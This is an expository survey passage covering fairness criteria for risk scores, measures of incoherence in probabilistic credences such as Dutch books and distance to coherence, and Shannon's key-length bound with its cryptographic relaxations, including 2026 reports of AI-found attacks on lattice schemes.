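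Some evidence suggests that models can at least come closer to meeting several criteria at once. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) adjust a model's output using integer programming, an optimisation method that uses whole-number variables. They aim for equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal PPVs, allowing small violations of each. In their experiments, the adjustment improved fairness on these criteria simultaneously, with little loss of performance.

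Whether two false positive rates count as close depends too on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio. If a classifier labels few people as high risk, every group's false positive rate is low, so the differences between groups are small. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.8, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 3.7%. They are within 5 percentage points of each other, but the first is more than twice the second. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments to avoid this problem.

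However, ratios are a poor test of false negative rates when the list is short, because it misses nearly everyone who should be on it. In the diabetes data, suppose a list of about 5% of patients has a PPV of 70% and an FPR of 4% for both sexes. By the identity, the FNR is 99% for women and 89% for men. Their ratio is 1.12, so the list passes, but it includes 11% of the men with diabetes and only 1% of the women with diabetes. This may be why lists could pass in these data even though the odds for the two sexes differ by a factor of 11.

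### Separate requirements for scores and decisions

One way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decisions that people base on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits this approach to Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who worked out exactly when suitable scores exist.

The example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows a simple version, in which each group has its own cutoff. With a common cutoff of 0.5, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and reduces its false negative rate to 26.6%, so both nearly match the other group's. The score remains calibrated, but this group's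 PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% in the other group. People with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 are also labeled high-risk in the group with the lower base rate and low-risk in the other.

Equal error rates do not give equal selection rates either. After the change of cutoff, the classifier labels about 49% of one group and 41% of the other as high risk. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the gap in selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, is always at least

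$$|p_a-p_b|\cdot|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|$$

in each group, where the true positive rate TPR is 1 − FNR. If the error rates are exactly equal, the gap in selection rates equals this product. One can shrink it by ignoring the score for a random fraction of people and giving them all the same label. Doing this for half of them halves the gap in selection rates, but it also halves TPR − FPR, the classifier's ability to tell positives from negatives.

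## Degrees of incoherence in beliefs

A risk score can fail to match what happens, but probabilities can also conflict with one another regardless of what happens. Suppose someone has a *credence* (a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. If they regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for another that pays £1 if it does not, we can sell them both tickets for a total of £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20p whether or not it rains.

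A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this one, in which each bet is fair by the bettor's own odds but the whole set loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Bruno de Finetti turned it into a theorem. If people buy and sell bets at prices set by their credences, they are open to a Dutch book exactly when those credences break the probability axioms. The axioms require that no credence is negative, that logical truths have credence 1, and that the credence in "X or Y" is the sum of the separate credences when X and Y cannot both be true. Credences that obey the axioms are *coherent*. It is easy to show that coherent credences rule out a Dutch book. They give every bet at these prices an expected gain of zero, so no combination of bets can lose in every case.

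The theorem only distinguishes coherent credences from incoherent ones. Credences of 0.5 and 0.501 in A and not-A are incoherent, and so are credences of 1 and 1. Most people's credences are probably incoherent too. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) cites psychological studies in which people break the axioms, for example by judging "X and Y" more probable than X alone. It therefore matters how much someone with nearly coherent credences can lose.

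### Why the loss needs a scale

Let the ticket on A pay s pounds and the ticket on not-A pay t pounds. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 gains 0.4s − 0.6t if it rains and 0.4t − 0.6s if it does not. They lose in both cases only if neither payout is 1.5 times the other or more, and the sure loss is then

$$0.6\min(s,t)-0.4\max(s,t).$$

With equal payouts of s, the sure loss is 0.2s, so tickets that pay £1 million produce a sure loss of £200,000. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.501 loses only 0.001s, but this is also £200,000 if the tickets pay £200 million. Without a limit on the stakes, anyone with incoherent credences can lose any amount, so the size of the loss does not distinguish slight incoherence from severe incoherence.

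In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane therefore divided the sure loss by the amount that one side puts at risk. Their later paper *Measures of incoherence* (2002) considers six indices. The size of a single bet can be the most the bettor can lose, the most the opponent can lose, or the sum of the two (the total stake). For several bets, the size is either the sum of the individual sizes or the largest of them. Each index is the highest ratio of sure loss to size that an opponent can achieve. In the rain example, equal payouts give the highest ratio for all six.

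| Size of a bet | Loss divided by the sum of sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Most the bettor can lose | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Most the opponent can lose | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total stake | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The choice between rows matters most for credences in contradictions. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in a contradiction will pay 1p for a £1 ticket that can never pay out. They lose everything they put at risk, so the index in the top row is 1, as it would be for a credence of 0.99. The opponent risks nothing, so the index in the middle row is infinite for both credences. Only the index based on the total stake distinguishes them, giving 0.01 and 0.99.

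The columns treat multiple errors differently. If the same person also has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about an unrelated question, the sure loss on £1 tickets doubles to 40p. The sum of the stakes also doubles, so that index stays at 0.1, while dividing by the largest stake gives 0.4. When the index divides by a sum, an opponent can sometimes get a higher ratio by ignoring some of the bettor's credences. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999) gives an example in which someone has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. An opponent who sells £1 tickets on the first two makes a sure profit of 30p while risking 70p, a ratio of 3/7. Selling the third as well raises the profit to 50p but the risk to £1.50, which lowers the ratio to 1/3. De Bona and Staffel prefer to divide by the largest total stake, because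 that index reflects errors anywhere in a person's credences, not just the worst one.

Schervish and colleagues also apply their indices to the common practice of testing hypotheses at the same significance level however precise the measurement is. Suppose a statistician measures a quantity that is either 0 or 1, with normally distributed error, and always uses the most powerful test that wrongly rejects 0 in 5% of cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this amounts to starting with a probability of 0.76 for 0 when the error has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.67 when it has a standard deviation of 2. But the instrument's precision is no reason to change the starting probability, and an opponent who trades on the difference can guarantee the statistician a loss of up to 8.3% of the amount the statistician puts at risk. For credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the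 figure is 16.7%.

### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

We can also measure incoherence without bets, by how far credences must move to become coherent. If we plot the credence in A against the credence in not-A, the coherent pairs form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the rain example is the point (0.6, 0.6). The changes needed to reach the segment add up to at least 0.2. If we count only the larger of the two changes, the minimum is 0.1.

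*Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) proves that these two indices, shown in the bottom row of the table, always agree, and credits Robert Nau with similar earlier results. If each ticket pays at most £1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that restores coherence. If the payouts add up to at most £1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest possible value of the largest single change when restoring coherence.

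The proof uses linear programming, but an equivalent argument treats the bets as a game. Let cᵢ be the credence in statement i, sᵢ the stake on it (negative if the bettor sells the ticket), and wᵢ its truth value, 1 or 0. The bettor's loss is the sum of sᵢ(cᵢ − wᵢ). The opponent picks stakes to make the loss large, and an imaginary second player picks the state of the world to make it small. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the opponent can guarantee just as much as if the second player had to move first, choosing a state at random with probabilities that the opponent knows. A random choice replaces each wᵢ with a probability pᵢ, and these probabilities are coherent. Hence

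$$\max_s\,\min_w\sum_i s_i(c_i-w_i)=\min_{p\text{ coherent}}\,\max_s\sum_i s_i(c_i-p_i).$$

If every stake is between −1 and 1, the opponent's best reply on the right is to bet the maximum on every gap, which gives the sum of |cᵢ − pᵢ|. If the absolute values of the stakes can sum to at most 1, the opponent bets everything on the largest gap. Incoherent credences lie at a positive distance from the coherent ones, so the sure loss is positive. This proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem.

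An incoherent person can always be made to lose money for certain, but when stakes are limited, that loss can be arbitrarily small. If someone's credences need a total change of d to become coherent, and they trade at most one £1 ticket on each statement, their certain loss is at most £d. Whether an incoherence counts as small depends on how it is measured, especially when there are many statements. Suppose 1,000 horses run a race and someone has a credence of 0.002 in each of them winning. Reducing every credence by 0.001 restores coherence, so the largest change is only 0.001, but the total change is 1. At the original credences, buying a £1 ticket on every horse costs £2 in total and returns £1.

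De Bona and Finger also proved that no measure of incoherence can be zero only for coherent credences, vary continuously, and stay the same when we delete a credence that belongs to no minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of incoherent credences that becomes coherent if we remove any one of them. Suppose someone has credences of 0.5 + ε in "rain and wind", 0.5 in "rain without wind" and 0.8 in "rain". For small positive ε, the only minimal conflict is between the first two, so the third should not affect the measure. As ε goes to zero, the first two become compatible, so the measure must go to zero. But at ε = 0 the three credences are still incoherent, because the first two imply a credence of 1 in "rain". De Bona and Finger keep continuity and weaken the requirement about deleting credences.

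### Accuracy and exploitability

An index of incoherence is useful as a standard only if a lower value brings some benefit. Julia Staffel argues that some ways of becoming more coherent make a person both less exploitable and certain to be more accurate. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* sets out and criticises her argument.

The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between credences and truth values. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both to 0.55 reduces the score to 0.505 and halves the sure loss on £1 tickets to 10p. Lowering both to 0.5 reduces the score to 0.5 and removes the sure loss. In this example, the first half of the move brings three quarters of the gain in accuracy, so people who never reach coherence can get part of the benefit.

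De Bona and Staffel proved that a move of this kind exists for a broad class of inaccuracy measures. The move goes straight toward the nearest coherent credences, using the distance that matches the inaccuracy measure, and every step guarantees better accuracy. It also reduces exploitability. The coherent credences form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), so moving a tenth of the way toward any of them reduces both of the distances that match Dutch book losses by at least a tenth.

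A lower index does not guarantee better accuracy if the person moves in some other direction. Credences of 0.9 and 0.15 are much closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but their Brier score is 1.53 if it stays dry. What the index does measure is how much guaranteed accuracy a person is missing. For the Brier score, the squared straight-line distance from credences c to the nearest coherent credences q equals the largest improvement that any alternative is certain to bring. Switching to q improves the score by at least |c − q|² in every case, because q is the closest point of a convex set. No alternative r can guarantee more, because its expected improvement under the probabilities q is

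$$|c-q|^2-|r-q|^2.$$

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the missed accuracy is 0.02, and for 0.9 and 0.15 it is 0.00125. The same equality holds for every continuous accuracy measure that adds up a score for each statement, provided that coherent people always expect their own credences to be the most accurate under that measure.

Concluding that missing less is better requires a further premise. Turning down a certain extra £90 seems a worse mistake than turning down a certain extra £1, even if the person who turns down the £90 ends up richer. This intuition supports the premise but does not prove it.

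### Good decisions and sure losses

Konek accepts that a Dutch book reveals a defect in someone's credences, but denies that the size of the sure loss measures how well those credences guide action. Suppose the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 knows that the chance of rain is 0.6. The nearest coherent credences in straight-line distance are 0.5 and 0.5. If someone then offers a £1 ticket on rain for 55p, the person will buy it with a credence of 0.6 in rain, for an expected gain of 5p, but refuse it with a credence of 0.5. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 therefore removes the sure loss but makes the decision worse. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 would also remove the sure loss, and the person would still buy the ticket.

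In Konek's example, a coin has a known 0.2 chance of landing heads. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are incoherent and allow a sure loss of 0.6p on £1 tickets. But in every choice between two options that depends on the coin, their expected results, calculated from the known chance, are at least as good as those of the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5, and in some choices they are better.

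Konek acknowledges that Staffel does not claim people should always move to the nearest coherent credences. Konek objects to the measure of practical value, and the paper proposes another. The new measure is the average, over two-option decisions, of how far the option that a credence recommends falls short of the better option, with each decision weighted by how likely it is or how much the person cares about it. Under weak assumptions, this average has the same mathematical form as a measure of inaccuracy, so for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones guarantee a smaller average shortfall.

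For credences in a statement and its negation, Konek proves that some small step toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value, provided the measures of the two are similar enough. Some reasonable measures are not similar enough. For example, if a "spherical" score measures accuracy and a logarithmic score measures practical value, no step toward coherence from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 guarantees both improvements. Konek does not fully defend the similarity condition, so the case for approximate coherence still depends on which decisions people face or care about.

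### Rankings that a coin toss can reverse

Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* raises a different problem, about learning. Two people have beliefs about θ, the probability that a coin lands tails. Each spreads their belief over the values of θ from 0 to 1, and the beliefs are coherent only if the total is 1. The first person's density is 1/(1 − θ), whose total is infinite. The second person's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), whose total is π. After one toss, both apply Bayes's rule, multiplying the density by θ if the coin lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads.

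| | Total before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| Second person | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The second person starts out less incoherent than the first and stays that way if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first person is perfectly coherent and the second is not. Both followed the same rule, so the change in ranking depends only on the toss. Babic concludes that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people are "unduly sensitive to luck".

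The example requires that neither person rescales the total to 1 after the toss, although Bayesian statisticians usually rescale when they can. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence the indices are meant to measure. But without rescaling, even a coherent person who starts with a uniform density has a total of 1/2 after one toss. The updating rule thus creates incoherence, which weakens the example as an objection to the indices. Babic answers that people interested only in whether credences are coherent can rescale freely, but that ranking incoherent credences gives a reason not to rescale.

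De Bona and Staffel do the opposite, using the index to choose the updating rule. Under what they call *tolerant conditionalization*, a person's plans for responding to evidence should not increase the sure loss that their present credences allow. In one of their examples, someone has credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.2 in not-B. The sure loss on £1 tickets is 10p. The usual formula sets the credence in A after learning B to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, but planning to do this raises the sure loss to 14.4p. Planning to move to 0.5 does not raise it, because the nearest coherent credences reduce the credence in B to 0.8.

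This rule produces coherent credences after the evidence arrives, so no reversal can occur among people who follow it. However, De Bona and Staffel define it for a finite list of statements. Babic's first person is infinitely far from every coherent set of beliefs, so there is no nearest one to use.

### The cost of finding out

Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. De Bona and Finger note that checking a finite list of credences for coherence is *NP-complete* (both NP-hard and in NP). With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and the credences are coherent if some probability distribution over these combinations matches them. If any distribution matches m credences, so does one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 combinations, so a proof of coherence can be short even when it is hard to find.

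Even a rough estimate of the distance to coherence is hard to compute in the worst case. Suppose someone's only credence is 1 in some complicated formula. If any combination of truth values makes the formula true, this credence is coherent and the distance is 0. Otherwise the formula is a contradiction, and the distance is 1. A polynomial-time program that always estimated the distance to within 0.4 could therefore be used to decide whether any given formula can be true, which is an NP-hard problem. An opponent with limited computing power would have the same difficulty recognizing a sure win, because a bet against the formula is certain to win only if the formula is a contradiction.

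Many practical cases are easier. Linear-programming methods can add combinations of truth values only when needed, and De Bona and Finger cite programs that handle thousands of probabilities. Computing the smallest total change takes practically the same amount of computation as checking coherence. Another relaxation, logical induction, requires coherence only in the limit.

### Inconsistent choices

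Economists use similar indices for inconsistent spending. Suppose a shopper buys basket X for £10 when basket Y costs £8. The next week, the shopper buys Y for £10 when X costs £8. Each week they could have bought the other basket and saved £2, so their choices imply both that they prefer X to Y and that they prefer Y to X.

Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how much waste we must allow to remove the contradiction. It counts a choice as evidence of a preference only if the rejected basket cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and takes the largest e (strictly, the upper limit) at which no contradiction remains. Here the index is 0.8, so the shopper's behaviour is consistent if we allow 20% waste. The *money pump index* of Echenique, Lee and Shum is closer to a Dutch book. A trader who foresaw these purchases could buy each basket when it cost £8 and sell it to the shopper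 for £10. The profit would be £4 on total spending of £20, or 20%.

The two indices differ when one choice is much less wasteful than the other. If X had cost £9.90 in the second week, allowing for 1% waste would be enough to disregard that choice, so Afriat's index would be 0.99. The trader would still make £2.10 on £20 of spending, so the money pump index would be 10.5%.

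## Secrecy with keys shorter than the message

An opponent with limited computing power may be unable to find a Dutch book against someone whose credences are incoherent. Modern encryption relies on the same kind of limit to protect long messages with short keys, although Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher cannot be perfectly secret if its key is shorter than the message.

### Perfect secrecy

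A cipher turns a message into a ciphertext using a secret key that the sender and receiver share. It has *perfect secrecy* if, for a randomly chosen key, the probability of each ciphertext is the same for every message. In Barak's example, an eavesdropper knows that a message is either "attack" or "retreat". Under perfect secrecy, both messages produce the same distribution of ciphertexts, so intercepting the ciphertext does not help the eavesdropper tell which was sent.

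The *one-time pad* achieves this. Its key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and the ciphertext is message ⊕ key, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. The message 101 and the key 011 give the ciphertext 110, and the receiver recovers 101 by computing 110 ⊕ 011. An eavesdropper who intercepts 110 cannot rule out any three-bit message, because for each one exactly one key encrypts it to 110.

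| Message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that gives 110 | 110 | 111 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |

All eight keys are equally likely, so every message had a 1/8 chance of producing 110.

The key is safe for only one message. If a sender encrypts messages x and y with the same key k, anyone who intercepts both ciphertexts can compute (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y, which shows exactly where the messages differ.

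Shannon's theorem states that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as messages. Smith and Dodis, in *Secrecy of High-Entropy Sources*, give a short proof. By perfect secrecy, any ciphertext that can occur can occur for every message, so for every message some key decrypts the ciphertext to that message. Each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, so there are at least as many keys as messages. A one-gigabyte file therefore needs a one-gigabyte key, which the sender has to deliver secretly in advance and never use again.

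### Tolerating a small leak

Letting the attacker learn a tiny amount does not make a shorter key possible, and neither does limiting the attacker's computing power alone. Cryptographers had long known both facts, but Dodis could not find a clean proof of both, and *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited* gives one for each.

In Dodis's security test, an attacker sees a random message paired either with its own ciphertext or with a ciphertext drawn from a distribution independent of the message, and accepts or rejects the pair. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between the acceptance rates for real and unrelated pairs. A cipher has error ε if, for some choice of the independent distribution, no attacker's advantage exceeds ε. The definition also lets decryption fail with probability γ, to cover ciphers that allow errors in order to shorten the key.

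Let K be the number of keys and N the number of messages. If the attacker has unlimited time, then

$$K \ge (1-\varepsilon-\gamma)N.$$

The proof uses an attacker who tries every key and accepts if any key decrypts the ciphertext to the given message. This attacker accepts a real pair with probability at least 1 − γ, since the true key is among those tried. If the ciphertext is unrelated to the message, each key's decryption is independent of the message and matches it with probability at most 1/N. With K keys, the attacker therefore accepts an unrelated pair with probability at most K/N. Its advantage is at least 1 − γ − K/N, so this quantity cannot exceed ε.

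If decryption always works, the key can be shorter than the message by at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits. This limit is about 0.0000014 bits for ε = 0.000001, one bit for ε = 1/2, and about ten bits for ε = 0.999. It is the same whether the message is 100 bits long or a gigabyte.

The one-bit saving is achievable, but only by a poor cipher. If we fix the first bit of a one-time pad's key at 0, the first bit of every message travels unencrypted. An attacker who checks only this bit accepts every real pair of message and ciphertext and half of the unrelated pairs, an advantage of exactly 1/2. Barak shows that whenever the key is one bit shorter than the message, an attacker can tell some two messages apart at least 75% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. This holds even if the cipher spreads the leak over the whole message.

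Removing fewer keys leaks less information. For example, a one-time pad might exclude the all-zero key because it leaves the message unchanged. This makes the pad less secure, since the ciphertext 110 now rules out the message 110. *Lecture Notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) gives the attacker's best advantage in telling two messages apart as 1/(2ⁿ − 1) for n-bit keys, or 1/7 for three bits.

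Reyzin also considers a very weak requirement, that an attacker cannot tell any two messages apart with certainty. If encryption uses no randomness apart from the key, even this requires a key at least half as long as the message. With K possible keys, one message has at most K ciphertexts, and decrypting those with every key gives at most K² messages. If the number of possible messages, N, is larger than K², some other message never produces any of those ciphertexts, so an attacker can always distinguish the two.

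Leakage can also be measured by how many bits the ciphertext removes, on average, from the attacker's uncertainty about the message. Dodis proves that, under this measure, each bit leaked saves at most one bit of key if messages are uniformly random and decryption is reliable.

### Limiting the attacker's time

Now suppose that the attacker has limited time but must have no advantage at all. Dodis proves that

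$$K \ge (1-\gamma)N$$

as long as the attacker has time to read a message and its ciphertext. For a million-bit message with a ciphertext of the same length, that is about two million steps.

The proof uses a very simple attacker for each message m and ciphertext c, a program that accepts only the pair (m, c). If none of these programs has any advantage, m encrypts to c with exactly the probability that the unrelated distribution assigns to c. This holds for every m and c, so the cipher is perfectly secret, even against attackers with unlimited time.

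To bound the number of keys, we pick a message and an unrelated ciphertext, and decrypt the ciphertext with a fresh random key. The result is independent of the message, so the two match with probability at most 1/N. We have just shown that real pairs have the same distribution as unrelated ones, so the same bound holds when the ciphertext came from the message. In that case, the fresh key is the true key with probability 1/K, and decryption with the true key succeeds with probability 1 − γ on average. So (1 − γ)/K is at most 1/N.

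Allowing decryption errors can shorten the key, but only if the cipher gives up on decrypting some messages correctly. For example, a cipher can apply a one-time pad to half of the possible messages and encrypt every other message as if it were one fixed message from that half. This shortens the key by one bit, but half the messages are decrypted wrongly.

### Relaxing both requirements

Each relaxation alone leaves Shannon's limit nearly intact. Together they can remove it.

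| | No advantage allowed | Advantage up to ε allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with unlimited time | K ≥ (1 − γ)N | K ≥ (1 − ε − γ)N |
| Attacker with limited time | K ≥ (1 − γ)N | Short keys are possible if one-way functions exist |

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A polynomial-time program can compute f(x) from x, but any polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that output. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c, where n is the length of x. The traditional candidate is multiplying two large primes, since factoring the product seems to take far longer, although a large quantum computer could do it quickly with Shor's algorithm.

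A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from a truly random one with more than negligible advantage. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to gain one bit from a one-way function f that permutes the n-bit strings. Their generator takes two random n-bit strings x and r and outputs f(x), r and a single bit b, which is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. For example, if x = 1011 and r = 0110, the relevant bits of x are the second and third, which are 0 and 1, so b = 1. The strings f(x) and r are uniformly random, and Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could predict b from them noticeably better than by guessing could also recover x from f(x).

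The generator turns 2n bits into 2n + 1. To get a million bits, we set the extra bit b aside, use the other 2n bits as the next seed, and repeat a million times. If a program could distinguish the million collected bits from random ones with advantage a, we could use it to attack a single step with advantage at least a/1,000,000. Since the advantage against a single step is negligible, a must be negligible too. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later built a generator from any one-way function, whether or not it is a permutation.

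To encrypt a long message, the sender uses the short key as the seed and combines the generator's output with the message, as in a one-time pad. An attacker who could distinguish the ciphertext from a random string could also distinguish the generator's output from a random string, by combining the ciphertext with the known message. The cipher's error is therefore no larger than the generator's.

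With a 128-bit key and a million-bit message, an attacker with unlimited time breaks this cipher almost completely. Only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pads can occur, so a ciphertext rules out nearly every message. But trying all the keys at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. An attacker with limited time can still guess the key with probability 1/2¹²⁸, which is far too small to matter in practice but is not zero, so the security guarantee needs a tolerance as well as a time limit.

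### The assumption behind short keys

Dodis credits Impagliazzo and Luby with proving in 1989 that one-way functions are also necessary for any cipher that beats Shannon's bound.

The argument is simple for a cipher that always decrypts correctly and has at most half as many keys as messages. Let f take a key, a message and any other random bits the encryption uses, and return the message with its ciphertext. If a fast program could reverse f 90% of the time, an attacker could use it to test whether a message and a ciphertext belong together. Instead of trying every key, the attacker would run the program and accept the pair if it found a key that encrypts the message to the ciphertext. This test would accept 90% of real pairs but at most half of unrelated ones, because a ciphertext can decrypt to at most half of the messages. If the cipher is secure, every fast program must therefore fail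 to reverse f at least a tenth of the time. A standard construction, which applies f to many independent inputs at once, turns f into a fully one-way function.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, we could reverse any easily computed function by finding an input one bit at a time. A "yes" answer to the question "Does some input starting with 0 give this output?" is easy to check, so a polynomial-time program could answer the question and then do the same for each later bit.

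P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. It guarantees only worst-case hardness, whereas a cipher needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key and that the sender can generate together with their solutions. Getting past Shannon's limit therefore requires an assumption that implies P ≠ NP and appears to be stronger.

### Restricting the messages or the key

Another relaxation keeps the unlimited attacker but assumes that the message is hard to guess. Russell and Wang introduced this idea, called *entropic security*, in 2002, and Smith and Dodis study it further. A random message has *min-entropy* t if its most likely value has probability 2⁻ᵗ. A cipher for n-bit messages is secure if, for every message distribution with min-entropy at least n − λ, seeing the ciphertext improves the attacker's chance of answering any yes-or-no question about the message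 by at most ε. The parameter λ limits how far the message may be from uniformly random.

Russell and Wang needed a key of about λ + 3 log₂(1/ε) bits, which Smith and Dodis reduced to λ + 2 log₂(1/ε). If λ is 100 and ε is one in a million, about 140 bits are enough for a message of any greater length. In one of their ciphers, the sender picks a random n-bit string a, multiplies it by the short key s in a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, and sends a together with m ⊕ (a·s). Since a is public, it does not count as part of the key, but sending it doubles the length of the transmission.

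Shannon's bound still applies to the predictable part of the message. Suppose the first λ bits are an order that the attacker has narrowed to two possibilities, and the remaining bits are random. The whole message still has min-entropy at least n − λ, so the cipher must hide the order. The cipher therefore works as an ordinary cipher for λ-bit messages, and its key must have about λ bits.

The definition is therefore risky when nobody knows how predictable the message is. Smith and Dodis ask what happens if the adversary "knows more than you think". If a text has one bit of min-entropy per eight-bit character, λ is seven eighths of the text's length, and the key must be nearly as long as the text. If the attacker knows that the message is either "attack" or "retreat", entropic security barely shortens the key.

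The key may also be imperfectly random. In *Does Privacy Require True Randomness?*, Bosley and Dodis (2006) consider users who know only that their key comes from some family of distributions. They prove that if such an n-bit key can encrypt b bits, a fixed procedure can extract about b − log₂ n nearly perfect random bits from it. For example, if a 1,000-bit key can perfectly encrypt 100 bits, users can extract about 70 bits whose distribution is within 0.001 of uniform and use them as an ordinary one-time pad.

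Very short messages are an exception. A key that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 can perfectly encrypt one bit, by adding the key to the bit and taking the remainder after division by 3, even though no fixed rule can turn that key into a fair coin toss.

### Assumptions that can fail

Because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, practical ciphers rely on particular problems that have resisted attack so far. In 2026, AI models found faster attacks on several of them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on AES, the most widely used short-key cipher, in a version weakened by having fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack did not affect any system in use.

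A larger revision in November concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) depend on lattice problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use *module lattices*, whose repeating algebraic structure makes the schemes more efficient.

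An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as about

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where n is the size of each structured component and k is the number of components. For fixed k this is *quasi-polynomial*: the exponent grows with n, but only as fast as log n. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 1,024, far below the 2¹⁰²⁴ of an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

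Before Anthropic released the paper, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that two of the main structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". The dependence on k weakens that conclusion. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k while n stays at 256, so the improvement in n does not directly help an attacker. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions, and that older attacks need much less computation. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's (2026) *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson says that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the extra computation that a larger k requires.

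Expert reactions differed. According to a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes, Anthropic said the algorithm lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major standards. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its own standards. CIRG regards Anthropic's findings as evidence that lattices without the extra structure are secure, because Anthropic found no better attack on them and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundation. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain hard problems take to solve.

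Other assumptions fared worse. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", so the affected systems were never as secure as their users believed. Someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago could use such a discovery to read them now.

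No discovery of this kind can reveal a message protected by a properly used one-time pad, since the proof of its secrecy places no limit on the attacker's methods. With short keys, even a better cipher cannot evade Shannon's bound against an unlimited attacker. Users of short keys can only spread the risk across schemes, and CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For instance, a sender can combine a message with the outputs of two pseudorandom generators that have independent keys, and the result is secure if either generator is. If both fail, Dodis's bound still applies to the two short keys together, and the ciphertext rules out almost every message.

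## Problems that stay hard to solve approximately

Many problems in planning deliveries and laying out circuits are NP-hard. A solution within 1% of the best would often be good enough, so it matters whether such a solution is easier to find than the best one.

An algorithm for a maximisation problem has *approximation ratio* α if the value of its solution is always at least α times the largest possible. For a minimisation problem, α is at least 1, and the value is always at most α times the smallest possible.

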